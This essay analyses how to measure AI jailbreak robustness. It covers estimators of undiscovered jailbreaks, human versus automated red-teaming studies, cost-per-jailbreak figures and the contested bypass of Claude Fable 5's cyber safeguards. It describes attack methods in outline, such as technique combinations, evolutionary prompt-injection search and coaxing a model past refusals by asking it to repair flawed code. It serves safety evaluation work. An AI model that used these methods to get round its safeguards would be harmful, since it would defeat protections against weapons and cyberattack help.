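The count depends on how broad the patches are. A patch that blocks nearly everything would suggest a single weakness, so the developer should limit how many more harmless requests the model refuses after each patch. If each patch instead blocks only one wording, a single weakness will look like dozens. *AI Security Leaderboard* adapts public jailbreaks instead of copying them, because companies patch the exact prompts that circulate widely, while the underlying mechanism still works in a new form.

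The order of patching can also change the count, since a patch for jailbreak A may stop jailbreak B when a patch for B wouldn't stop A. Only the developer can run this patching test on a closed model, so outsiders have to group attacks by their wording or technique.

### 448 jailbreaks, or about 20

The number of distinct jailbreaks can depend heavily on what counts as one, as FAR.AI's leaderboard shows. *AI Security Leaderboard* builds attacks from 67 known techniques, including 23 core strategies that carry the harmful request. Each attack uses one core strategy and may add supporting techniques, a change of format or encoding, and a follow-up message. FAR.AI tested 1,000 random combinations and 500 that an experienced red-teamer had chosen, and counted each combination that worked as a distinct universal jailbreak.

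| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Random combinations that worked | 63 | 18 |
| Expert combinations that worked | 385 | 231 |
| Total combinations | 448 | 249 |
| Core strategies that worked (inferred) | 18–23 | 11–23 |

The last row follows from the red-teamer's even division of the 500 combinations among the 23 core strategies, or about 22 each. The 385 combinations that worked on Grok must therefore cover at least 18 core strategies, and the 231 that worked on Gemini at least 11. Grok has 1.7 times as many jailbreaks as Gemini when counting combinations, but the two could have the same number when counting core strategies.

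The number of working combinations also grows with the number tested. FAR.AI estimates that more than 100 million combinations are possible. Of the random ones it tried, 6.3% worked on Grok and 1.8% on Gemini. At a 6.3% success rate, Grok would have more than six million "distinct" jailbreaks. Success rates are easier to interpret because they don't depend on how many combinations FAR.AI tried.

When FAR.AI estimates what a jailbreak costs to find, it discounts combinations that resemble each other. The overlap between two combinations is the number of techniques they share divided by the number that appear in either, ignoring techniques common to all. If *n* equally good jailbreaks all have the same overlap *ρ* with one another, the effective number is

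*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*ρ*)

If jailbreaks overlap by one half, ten of them count as 1.8 distinct jailbreaks and 448 count as 2.0. FAR.AI doesn't apply this discount to its headline totals.

Jailbreaks that share techniques don't always exploit the same weakness, because some techniques in the random combinations had almost no effect. Two jailbreaks could share several useless techniques and differ in the one that works. But the expert's combinations probably rely on the same few weaknesses, since the red-teamer kept reusing a small set of effective techniques. FAR.AI also found that expert and random attacks succeeded in the same areas, and concluded that the expert had improved attacks on known weak points without finding new kinds of weak points.

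### Estimating what nobody has found

Ecologists have a similar problem when they use a sample of animals to estimate how many species live in a forest. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) applied their methods to software testing, treating each test input as an animal and each kind of program behaviour as a species. For jailbreaks, each success corresponds to an animal and each cluster of successes to a species.

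Suppose a campaign has 200 successes in 40 clusters, 12 of which contain only one success. The Good–Turing estimator puts the chance that the next success will belong to a new cluster at about 12/200, or 6%. Any of the 200 successes could have come last, and it would have belonged to a new cluster only if no other success shared that cluster, which is true of 12 of them. If 2% of attempts succeed, red-teamers would need about 830 more attempts on average to find a new cluster.

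*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) uses the same estimator to judge how many different meanings a language model's answers could have, because counting those in a small sample misses some.

The Chao1 estimator gives the total number of clusters, including those nobody has found:

1. Assume that the rare clusters are all equally easy to find, and that red-teamers find each one *λ* times on average in a campaign of this length.
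2. For chance finds, the ratio of clusters found twice to clusters found once is then *λ*/2. Here it is 6/12, so *λ* = 1.
3. The ratio of clusters found once to clusters never found is *λ*, so about 12 clusters remain unfound.
4. Adding the 40 known clusters gives 52.

In general, the estimate is the number of known clusters plus *f*₁²/(2*f*₂), where *f*₁ and *f*₂ are the numbers of clusters found once and twice. It is best read as a lower limit, because some clusters are usually harder to find than others and so more likely to be missed. It is also imprecise, with a standard approximate 95% interval here of 43 to 85 clusters.

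Both estimates also depend on the threshold. For the six prompts above, the estimated chance that the next success is new is 33% at a threshold of 0.9, 17% at 0.8 and zero at 0.7. An analyst could therefore make a campaign look complete by lowering the threshold so that more prompts count as the same jailbreak.

Software testers can use Good–Turing even when they find no errors. As *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains, the chance that the next input shows any new behaviour is then an upper limit on the chance that it exposes an error. This works less well for jailbreaks, because a language model may comply with a prompt it refused before, so a familiar approach that failed can still succeed.

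### Why prizes distort the estimates

Both estimators assume that successes are random, independent draws from a fixed set of possibilities. People competing for prizes don't produce successes this way, and a contest's rules can bias the estimates upward or downward.

Rules that pay for every success encourage participants to reuse jailbreaks, which can distort both estimates. If one participant in the example above submitted 200 more variations of a jailbreak from a well-known cluster, the Good–Turing estimate would fall from 6% to 3%, although nobody had explored anything new. Chao1 would stay at 52. But if the 12 people with one-off jailbreaks each repeated theirs on a second model, no cluster would have exactly one success. Good–Turing would then give a 0% chance of a new find and Chao1 would give 40 clusters, as if the campaign had found everything.

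Paying only for new ideas discourages people from submitting a jailbreak that someone else has already reported. More clusters then have a single success, so both estimates are likely to be too high.

Red-teamers also learn from their successes. *STADS* describes a similar problem with fuzzers, programs that generate test inputs automatically. A fuzzer that uses feedback to choose its next inputs can suddenly discover many new species, and Böhme suggests developing corrections for this. A red-teamer who discovers a new technique may likewise find several related clusters within hours, just after the estimators had suggested that few were left. Patches, new models and new scenarios also change the set of possible jailbreaks during a campaign.

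Counting how many participants found each cluster, instead of how many successes it had, removes most of the effect of reuse. If one person makes 63 submissions in the same cluster, they count once. In the injection contest, all five universal templates succeeded more than once, but four were each found by only one participant. This suggests that other participants would have found more templates if the contest had continued. However, Dziemian and colleagues clustered by wording, which weakens this evidence because two people who had the same idea but wrote it differently could be counted as having found separate templates.

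## Human effort compared with automated attacks

If automated attacks found everything that people find, developers could measure robustness in queries or dollars instead of human hours. Several studies have tested people and software against the same targets, but their results disagree, partly because the people and the software rarely had comparable budgets.

### People against six automated methods

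Scale AI's 2024 study found a wide gap in favour of people. Li and colleagues compared the two on four defences built on Llama 3 8B, a small open model, using 240 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. The human side worked like this:

1. A red-teamer had up to 30 minutes to get a harmful answer to a request.
2. If the answer covered only part of the request, a second red-teamer started again from scratch.
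3. A reviewer checked each apparent success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third red-teamer tried.
4. A language model made a final check.

The automated attacks used six published methods, and a request counted as a success if any of them worked. On three of the defences, people succeeded on 19.6 to 65.4 percentage points more of the requests than the six methods combined. On the fourth, a closed system called CYGNET, people succeeded on 70.4% of requests. The paper that introduced CYGNET had reported a 0% success rate for automated attacks, but under different conditions.

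The gap between human and automated attacks may reflect the test conditions more than human ingenuity. The automated methods had a single turn, while people could hold a conversation, and about 92% of the successful human attacks needed more than one turn. The automated methods also ran at their default settings and were not adapted to each defence.

Successful human attacks took between 12.6 and 17.3 minutes on average, depending on the defence. These averages exclude failures, which are censored observations. On CYGNET, people failed on about 71 requests. If each failure took one full half-hour, the total time per success would be 29 minutes, compared with the reported average of 16.5.

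The distortion is worse in the study's second experiment, which used a model whose developers had tried to remove its knowledge of hazardous biology. Red-teamers without biosecurity training spent 240 hours on 43 questions and beat the six methods combined by 25.6 points. Their successful attempts took 20.5 minutes on average. Even if they had succeeded on all 43 questions, their successful attempts would account for only about 15 of the 240 hours. They therefore spent an average of at least 5.6 hours per success.

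### Automated attacks that adapt to the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) gave automated attacks a much better chance of succeeding. It tested 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero, and achieved rates above 90% against most of them. The paper argues that earlier tests had reused old attacks or run generic methods with little compute, whereas a real attacker would study the defence and adapt.

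One of their methods was an evolutionary search for prompt injections. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, read a selection of past attempts and proposed new ones. The researchers' software ran these against the target, another model scored the results from 1 to 10, and the best attempts went back into the pool. The search had up to 800 queries for each scenario. These are some of the results on GPT-5 Mini:

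| Defence | Scenarios broken by a fixed attack | Scenarios broken by the search | Median queries, broken scenarios only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| Spotlighting | 0% | 47% | 73.5 |
| Repeating the user's request after outside text | 0% | 69% | 38 |
| PIGuard (a screening classifier) | 0% | 49% | 82 |
| MELON (compares two runs of the agent) | 0% | 71% | 110 |

The fixed attack would have made GPT-5 Mini look unbreakable even with no defence. The last column, like Scale's minutes, counts only successful attacks. With Spotlighting, the search broke fewer than half of the scenarios, so the median over all of them is above 800 queries, not 73.5.

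Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition with $20,000 in prizes, in which more than 500 people attacked 40 challenges and beat all of them. Participants wrote injections in a text box, watched the agent's reasoning and actions, and tried again.

The competition and the automated search had 29 scenarios in common. Participants collectively broke all 29, while the search broke 20 (69%). Of the three people who tried all 29, the best broke about 22 (75%), and the other two did worse than the search. The difference between the best person and the search is too small to show that either was better.

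Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison was uneven. Up to several hundred people tried each scenario, but the search ran only once, and its results varied a lot between runs. If every run had an independent 69% chance of success on every scenario, five runs per scenario would have a 92% chance of breaking all 29. This estimate is optimistic because some scenarios are surely harder than others, and every run might fail on the hardest ones. More queries within a single run would probably help less, because the search usually stopped improving after 100 to 200.

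The human score of 100% also depends on what counts as a successful attack. The competition's tables list a success rate of 0.0% for a few defended models, including GPT-5 behind a screening classifier. The figures probably differ because the competition required the agent to finish both the user's task and the attacker's, while the comparison with the search required only the attacker's. Very rare successes would also round to zero.

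### Users who wrote scripts

A third comparison, *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (Mulla, Dawson and colleagues, 2025), analysed logs from Crucible, a free platform where people practise attacking AI systems. Over 400 days, 1,674 users made 214,271 attempts on 30 challenges. When users automated at least part of their work on a challenge, they solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% when they worked by hand.

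Users chose whether to automate, and those who can write an attack script are probably better at the challenges anyway. The researchers' method of identifying automation adds to this bias. They first labeled sessions with more than 1,000 requests as automated and those with ten or fewer as manual, then used a trained classifier and language models for the less obvious cases. These rules counted someone who quit after five attempts as a manual failure and put the most persistent users in the automated group. Comparing the same users' results with and without scripts would remove much of this bias.

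Successful manual users, however, were faster than successful automated ones, by a factor of about five on some challenges. Timing started at the first submission, so it may have excluded time spent writing code beforehand, which would make automation look faster than it was.

### What each side had to spend

None of the three studies gave people and software equal budgets in time, queries or money.

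| Comparison | People | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Up to three tries of 30 minutes per request, with many turns | Six methods at default settings, with one turn |
| Nasr and colleagues | Several hundred people with no common limit, and $20,000 in prizes | One search of up to 800 queries per scenario |
| Mulla and colleagues | As long as each user liked | As many queries as each user chose to send |

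In Scale's study, the automated attacks probably made far more queries than the human red-teamers. One of the six automated methods, GCG, normally makes 512 queries in each of 500 rounds, or 256,000 for a single short attack, according to Nasr and colleagues. A person might manage a few dozen in half an hour. People therefore needed far fewer queries, but it's unclear whether they cost less, because a query to a small open model costs almost nothing and half an hour of an expert's time costs much more.

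In the competition, human attackers had many more independent starts than the automated attacks did. A fair test would give both sides the same budget per scenario, pay people for failed attempts too, and let the software restart as often as its budget allowed.

### FAR.AI's price for a first universal jailbreak

*AI Security Leaderboard* measures automated attacks in dollars. Its cost model imagines a careful attacker who draws random combinations of known techniques and tests them in two steps:

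1. **Screening.** Try a combination on eight requests in one domain, such as chemical weapons. Drop it unless it works on at least four.
2. **Confirmation.** Try the survivors on more requests, up to 103 in total. A combination counts as universal if it works on at least 75% of them. Stop at the first one that passes.

The test needs 103 requests to reliably distinguish a jailbreak that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time.

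The expected cost of finding a universal jailbreak is the price of one attempt, times the average number of attempts per combination, times the average number of combinations tried until one is universal. Suppose an attempt costs $0.10, 5% of combinations survive screening, and one in 50 is universal. If screening takes 8 attempts and each survivor gets 95 more, each combination takes 8 + 0.05 × 95 = 12.75 attempts on average, so finding the first universal jailbreak costs about $64. Without screening, it would cost about $515. In FAR.AI's estimates, screening cuts the cost by a factor of roughly five to eleven.

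FAR.AI then discounts combinations that resemble one another, which raises the cost. This step is debatable because, if an attacker draws combinations at random from the same pool, the average wait for one that works depends on how many work, not on how similar they are. The discount makes more sense for an attacker with a different pool, who might lack an idea that the working combinations share.

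Two sets of prices came out of the July 2026 tests. The simpler one divides what FAR.AI spent on random search by the number of universal jailbreaks it found, which gives about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The other is the expected cost of a first universal jailbreak in each domain:

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | over $14,200 |
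| Biological | over $14,200 | over $14,200 | over $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | over $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | over $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | over $14,200 |

The biology row may partly reflect grading errors. FAR.AI's staff labelled 600 answers by hand and found that the automated graders had missed a third of the true jailbreaks in biology. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average, below the required 75%. Grading errors can't be the whole explanation, though, because FAR.AI confirmed ten universal biology jailbreaks on the older Grok 4.3, and both Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked most plain biology requests before the model started to answer.

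### Why $14,200 is a floor, and for whom

FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so it could only estimate a lower limit on the cost of finding one. It divided the cost of the search by about three jailbreaks instead of the zero it found, just as the *T*/3 rule divides hours of unsuccessful searching by three. The true cost could be much higher, or infinite if no such jailbreak exists. The limit is the same for every model and domain where the search found nothing, so it can't show which of the two models is stronger.

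FAR.AI's figure of $14,200 is a lower limit, with 95% confidence, on the average cost of finding a universal jailbreak, if one exists. FAR.AI describes it as the least an attacker would have to spend, which is too strong. If the average were exactly $14,200 and every dollar had the same chance of success, an attacker who spent $1,000 would still have about a 7% chance of finding one.

The limit also holds only for attackers who search the way FAR.AI did. FAR.AI did not test attacks that adjust to the target's answers, which it says can be especially effective against the most robust models. The price covers queries but not the labour of collecting 67 techniques and building the software, so an attacker starting from nothing would pay more. But someone with a new idea might pay far less. Outside researchers reported a bypass of Claude Fable 5 within weeks of its launch, although a bypass isn't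 necessarily universal.

To meet FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a model must not reliably give usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks in response to known jailbreaks or easily found combinations of them. FAR.AI says that passing doesn't make a model secure. Failing is more informative, because other companies already use defences that block these attacks.

### Searching known techniques and inventing new ones

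The leaderboard's tests also measured how much an expert's knowledge shortens a search. An attacker picking from the expert's 500 combinations would need one or two tries on average to find a universal jailbreak on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with about 16 on Grok and 56 on Gemini for an attacker picking at random. On the two stronger models, neither the expert's combinations nor the random ones produced a universal jailbreak.

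However, the expert had to build every attack from the same catalogue of techniques as the random search, so this wasn't a test of human invention. A person free to try anything might have found a technique outside the catalogue, which the random search could not do.

The evolutionary search had more freedom because it could write any text. It tried different languages, formats and disguises, but Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy in a quick look through its attacks.

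FAR.AI's spending also allows a rough cost comparison between the search and the $20,000 competition. The company spent about $3,650 on random search against Grok 4.5 and $5,000 against Gemini 3.1 Pro, and made at least 40,000 attempts on each, or roughly ten cents an attempt. At that price, five searches of 800 queries would cost $400 per scenario, while the competition paid $500 in prizes per challenge. The searches would actually cost more, because agents' tasks are longer than chat requests and the attacking model also costs money. Still, the two budgets could well have been similar, and on the optimistic assumption above, five searches might have matched the human result.

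### Two rates from one automated attacker

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes automated attacks on Beam, an open-weight model released in November 2026. Reflection AI had Gray Swan test the model with Shade, an automated attacker trained partly on techniques that people had used in the Arena. Shade made up to 200 attempts per scenario. In biology, for example, a language model graded each attempt against five or six weighted criteria, and an attempt succeeded if it earned at least 13 of 18 points.

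Although attempts rarely succeeded in any domain, Shade broke most of the scenarios in cyber, influence operations, general harmful content and prompt injection, and fewer than half in biology and chemistry.

A low success rate per attempt can still break many scenarios. With 200 attempts per scenario, a uniform rate of 0.35% would break half of them. If far fewer scenarios break than the success rate implies, that would suggest the weaknesses are concentrated in certain scenarios, as it did for Claude Opus 4.5 in the injection contest.

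The size of the budget matters as much as the two rates. Beam looked much better in Reflection AI's own injection tests, where each task contained one fixed message and attacks succeeded only 3–4% of the time. Shade's results are easier to interpret than those of most human campaigns because Gray Swan used the same limit for every scenario. But an automated attacker has its own strengths and blind spots. Gray Swan trained Shade's injection attacker against Claude models, so it may be better at breaking them than at breaking Beam, and Reflection AI advises caution in comparing models.

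The human part of Beam's testing is harder to interpret. Two outside firms spent 1,500 hours testing 13 kinds of harm, or about 115 hours per kind if they divided their time evenly. Reflection AI trained the model on the failures they found, but doesn't say how many there were or how many of the hours were spent testing the final version. Because Beam is an open-weight model, a capable attacker may not need a jailbreak.

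### When red-teamers use AI

Reflection AI's staff also made more than 2,000 attack attempts over 96 hours, about one every three minutes, and used automated red-teamers alongside their own work in some categories. It's impossible to tell how much of the work people did. If software wrote most of the attempts, the staff searched far more in those 96 hours than they could have in the same time in 2022.

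Of the 347 cases in Crucible's logs that Mulla and colleagues counted as automated, 187 combined automated and manual sessions. These succeeded 63.1% of the time, compared with 76.9% for the 160 purely automated cases. People may have turned to scripts only after getting stuck by hand, so the gap doesn't show that human involvement hurts. The purely automated cases also took human effort, because somebody had to write or adapt the script and decide what it should try.

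Better tools make an hour of red-teaming more productive, so the time to first jailbreak can fall even if a safeguard has improved. Suppose a specialist needed 20 hours to break last year's system by hand. This year, with an AI attacker, she breaks its successor in five hours and spends $500 on queries. Measured in hours, the new system looks four times weaker. If her time is worth $200 an hour, the total cost fell from $4,000 to $1,500, a proportionally smaller drop. Neither measure shows how the systems would compare if she had used the same tools on both, and the new one might have taken longer to break.

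Organisers can make human hours easier to compare over time by also recording which AI tools people used, how many queries the tools sent and what they cost. They could also have a few people attack an old, unchanged system with current tools, which would show how much of a fall in the hours needed for a successful attack comes from the tools. Banning automation would keep hours comparable, but real attackers wouldn't follow the ban. Gray Swan's new rule that a person must direct every agent is a compromise, but what a person achieves in an hour will still depend on how good the agent is.

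### What each kind of attacker is good for

Automated attacks are better for comparisons. The same software can attack two versions of a system in the same way and repeat the test a month later, whereas human testers may tire, learn from the first version or choose the easier target. Software can also make enough attempts to estimate how often rare successes occur, which would take people thousands of hours. A developer who wants to know whether a patch has weakened the system elsewhere should probably start with automated attacks.

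People are better than software at finding weaknesses it wasn't programmed to look for, and much of the information the software uses came from people. Shade learned from attacks in the Arena, and FAR.AI took most of its catalogue from papers, code and forums where people share jailbreaks. If developers stopped paying for human red-teaming, their automated tests would gradually fall behind what attackers know. Human campaigns also show that rankings based on automated attacks can be badly misleading. In Scale's study, CYGNET resisted automated attacks better than another defence did, but people broke CYGNET more often than that defence.

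The human advantage in invention may not last. The evolutionary search relied on Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, and a stronger model might invent its own techniques. Developers could check for this by comparing each successful automated attack with a dated catalogue of known techniques. They could also have reviewers judge whether the idea is new, without telling them whether a person or a program wrote the attack.

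## How pre-release testing held up when Claude Fable 5 was released

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with a detailed account of how hard people had tried to break its cyber safeguards. Three days later, the US government imposed export controls on the model after learning of a reported bypass, and Anthropic took it offline for all users. Testers had not found a universal jailbreak before release, and Anthropic still knew of none at the end of June. The company's claim therefore seems to have been accurate, but it was little help in predicting the reported bypass, the export controls or the shutdown.

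Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic offers Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small number of trusted partners for defensive security work, and Fable 5 to everyone else. Fable 5's extra classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and a few other subjects. When a classifier flags a request in Anthropic's apps, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice.

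### What testers found before release

In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026), Anthropic describes realistic attack tasks, such as exploiting software vulnerabilities, writing ransomware and compromising a target system. Earlier Claude models could usually complete these tasks, so if red-teamers failed, it was probably because of the safeguards and not because the model lacked the ability. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to unblock most or all cyber tasks at once.

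| Tester | System attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public bounty, with Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two task-specific jailbreaks |
| Private bounty, with Gray Swan | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| UK AI Security Institute | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single requests, then some multi-step attacks |
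| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with Fable 5's safeguards | Five days adapting one strategy, about five on another technique | One browser exploit and several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs | Not stated | About 20 hours | No jailbreak |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | No task completed |

The best-known figure was 1,000 hours of testing, which CyberScoop described slightly differently from the card. CyberScoop reported that Anthropic had internal and external red teams test Fable 5 itself for 1,000 hours. According to the card, participants in the public bounty spent those hours on Opus 4.8, behind the same classifier as Fable 5 and a probe trained on the same data. That setup is a reasonable stand-in for Fable 5, but Anthropic acknowledges that it isn't identical.

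The hours are also a rough estimate. Anthropic believes that 100,000 attempts correspond to "on the order of" 1,000 hours, or one attempt every 36 seconds. If each attempt took two minutes, the total would be about 3,300 hours. Under the constant-hazard rule, 1,000 hours support the claim that finding a universal jailbreak takes at least 334 hours on average.

The private bounty found no jailbreaks, but this adds very little evidence of robustness. The public bounty produced two jailbreaks in 100,000 attempts. If a private submission had the same chance of success as a public attempt, 2,000 submissions would produce 0.04 jailbreaks on average, so there was a 96% chance of finding none. Anthropic found the private contest so hard for participants that it switched to paying them by the hour to keep them engaged.

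Specialist red-teamers at the UK AI Security Institute got further than the crowd. Within a few hours, they found a jailbreak that got Fable 5 to answer single requests about finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, though not reliably a whole one. The institute did not report a success rate. If the first jailbreak worked on more than three-quarters of cyber requests, it would have counted as universal on FAR.AI's leaderboard, though not under Anthropic's definition. The institute described these as interim results from a short testing window and warned against comparing the time taken with the times from its tests of other models, which include the six hours it spent on GPT-5.5.

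Trajectory Labs, a private testing company, had the most serious result. Its strategy got Opus 4.8, behind Fable 5's safeguards, to exploit a vulnerability in the Firefox browser. The company had developed the strategy against an earlier version and needed five days to adapt it to the launch configuration. It didn't find a universal jailbreak, but its strategy could have been much more dangerous on Fable 5 if it had worked there. Without safeguards, Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4% of Anthropic's Firefox trials, against 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic doesn't report whether anyone tried the strategy on Fable 5.

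The card lists several limits on the bounty results. Participants had no direct programming access to the model, so they couldn't automate their attacks heavily, and they couldn't rewind a conversation after the classifiers blocked it. Identity checks and a short schedule limited the number of attempts on Fable 5 itself. Anthropic's own automated attacker had fewer restrictions and could rewind, split a task into harmless-looking pieces and use up to 400 turns. It completed 5% of a set of short tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards.

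Anthropic summed up the evidence by calling its cyber safeguards "extremely difficult (though not impossible)" to break. Elsewhere in the card, it predicts more modestly that the classifiers should withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, which is a short time for a model on sale for months.

### Three days in public

Soon after the release, a well-known jailbreaker called Pliny the Liberator claimed to have got past Fable 5's restrictions. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny described using several AI agents to do the prompting and posted screenshots as evidence, with answers on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation.

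Anthropic denied that this was a jailbreak of its safety systems. It told SecurityWeek that Fable 5 hadn't written some of the answers, and that the rest contained only general information that was already public. In its view, Pliny had gotten the model to continue after a refusal, which is possible with nearly every language model and does not affect the separate classifiers.

Pliny and Anthropic may both have been right, because they were judging different layers of the safeguards. Pliny's screenshots are weak evidence that the model gave dangerous help, but outsiders can't check Anthropic's review of them. The 1,000 hours of bounty testing don't settle the disagreement, because participants attacked only cyber tasks.

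The bug-bounty company 0DIN tested the model more systematically in those first days. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 0DIN had 11 known jailbreaks that worked on Fable 5 on its first day, against 91 on Opus 4.8 and 130 on Opus 4.7. The suspension cut the testing short, so the true number for Fable 5 is probably higher and the improvement over Opus 4.8 less than eightfold. The figures are also the vendor's own, and a jailbreak that works on some requests may be useless for cyberattacks. Before release, one of Anthropic's partners tried 30 public jailbreaks on single cyber requests, and none worked.

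*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (16 June 2026) describes automated attacks on Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. Both models resisted most attacks. Disguising a request in a fixed way almost never worked, and most successful attacks adapted to the model's answers.

The report that led to the suspension came from researchers at Amazon. Kahn (2026) writes in *‘Fix this code’* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, discussed it in a call with the White House. At 5:21 pm Washington time on 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

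### Whether Amazon had found a jailbreak

Katie Moussouris, the founder of Luta Security, is the only outside expert who says she has read Amazon's paper, and she thinks it doesn't describe a jailbreak. In *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she explains that the researchers gave several Claude models code with known or deliberately planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security issues but agreed to repair it. The researchers then did several steps by hand to turn its output into scripts that tested the repairs. Moussouris argues that defenders do this every day, and that no developer could block it without making the model worse at fixing bugs.

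Anthropic had asked Moussouris for her opinion, but she said the company wasn't paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes. About a hundred security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Most of them hadn't seen the paper, so their signatures are evidence about the model's value to defenders more than about the finding.

Anthropic called the finding a minor bypass that reached only the probably harmless requests it blocks as a safety margin. When it repeated the tests on other models, several found the same vulnerabilities, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. In one case, Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. All eight models that Anthropic tried could do the same, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5.

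This comparison is good evidence that the answers in Amazon's report gave attackers almost no uplift, meaning help beyond what other tools already offer. It is weaker evidence about the technique, because the flaws were known or planted and less capable models could find them. Only a test on harder code could show whether the technique would get Fable 5 to find flaws that only a Mythos-class model can find. Anthropic said the technique exposed no capabilities unique to Mythos, but it hasn't described a test on harder code.

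After the model's return, Anthropic published a list of intended behaviour for its classifiers. They are meant to block exploit development but not benign uses such as fixing simple or known vulnerabilities. By that standard, the safeguards should have allowed most of the help Amazon got from Fable 5. The one answer containing exploit code was probably a real failure with little practical effect.

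The government's concern was reasonable, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it, and an attacker could use the same request to look for weaknesses in other people's code. According to Windows Report's *Anthropic's Fable 5 & Mythos AI Banned After Amazon's Warning, Report Claims*, officials saw export controls as the fastest way to limit misuse while Anthropic dealt with the problem. David Sacks, a White House adviser, said he hoped the company would fix the problem and Fable 5 would return to general release. But the order gave no specifics, and Anthropic says it received only verbal evidence. Senator Mark Warner questioned whether objective security concerns were the real motive. The suspension is therefore a poor measure of how serious the finding was.

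The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the department that issued the order, tested the safeguards before and after Anthropic changed them. According to Anthropic, the center's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". This doesn't contradict Amazon's report, because a safeguard can be strong overall and still have a narrow gap. Without the center's own account, outsiders can't tell what it tested or for how long.

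### Why a thousand hours gave so little warning

Participants in the bounty may well have seen the same behaviour as Amazon's researchers without reporting it. The bounty rewarded only completed attack tasks, so a participant who found that Fable 5 or its stand-in would repair insecure code would have earned nothing for it and had reason to keep working on the attack. Amazon's researchers had a different aim. More hours on the same tasks probably wouldn't have helped much, because the organisers had already decided which results counted.

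The pre-release results suggested that people would find narrow jailbreaks soon after release. Participants in the public bounty found two narrow, task-specific jailbreaks in 1,000 hours, or one per 500 hours, with a 95% interval from about 140 to 4,100 hours. If 500 people each spent two hours a day attacking a newly released model, they would match the bounty's total effort every day. At the bounty's rate, they would find about two narrow jailbreaks a day, with an 86% chance of at least one on the first day. At the ends of the interval, they would find about seven a day or one every four days. A policy of suspending a model over a single narrow jailbreak would therefore probably lead to a suspension within days of release.

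Anthropic made essentially this argument on the day of the order, writing that the same standard would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. It also said the potential jailbreaks people had disclosed to it were either entirely benign or minor. That is hard to reconcile with Trajectory Labs' browser exploit, unless Anthropic meant only findings on Fable 5.

Suppose a universal jailbreak takes 10,000 hours to find on average. Testers who spend 1,000 hours before release have a 90% chance of finding none. If the public then spends 1,000 hours a day looking, it has about a 26% chance of finding one in the first three days and a 50% chance within a week. Fable 5 went three days without a known universal jailbreak, which is consistent both with very strong safeguards and with safeguards that would have failed by the end of the month.

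These calculations assume that public attackers are as productive per hour as bounty participants. They could be less productive, since many would be beginners, or more productive, since they could use the programming access that bounty participants lacked, start again after a block and share what worked. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the system card, Zvi points out that attackers get mostly unlimited attempts and argues that they can see exactly which requests trigger the classifiers because the switch to Opus 4.8 is visible. However, Anthropic keeps Fable 5 conversations for 30 days to look for misuse, and persistent attackers may lose their accounts.

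The public may not have had quite the same system as the testers either. Within two days of the launch, Anthropic changed a safeguard against helping competitors build AI models, and it said it was adjusting the cyber and biology classifiers to block fewer harmless requests. Such changes could open small gaps that pre-release testers had no chance to find, though there is no evidence that they caused the bypass Amazon's researchers found.

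### The new classifier and what came after

The government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to some US organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

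Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic says that in the rest, the model may give information, but not enough to help an attacker. Testing against a known technique doesn't show how long it would take to find a new one. Anthropic also hasn't said how many cases it tried or how much they varied from the original. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of at least one success, although Anthropic could easily notice the 99 or so that were blocked.

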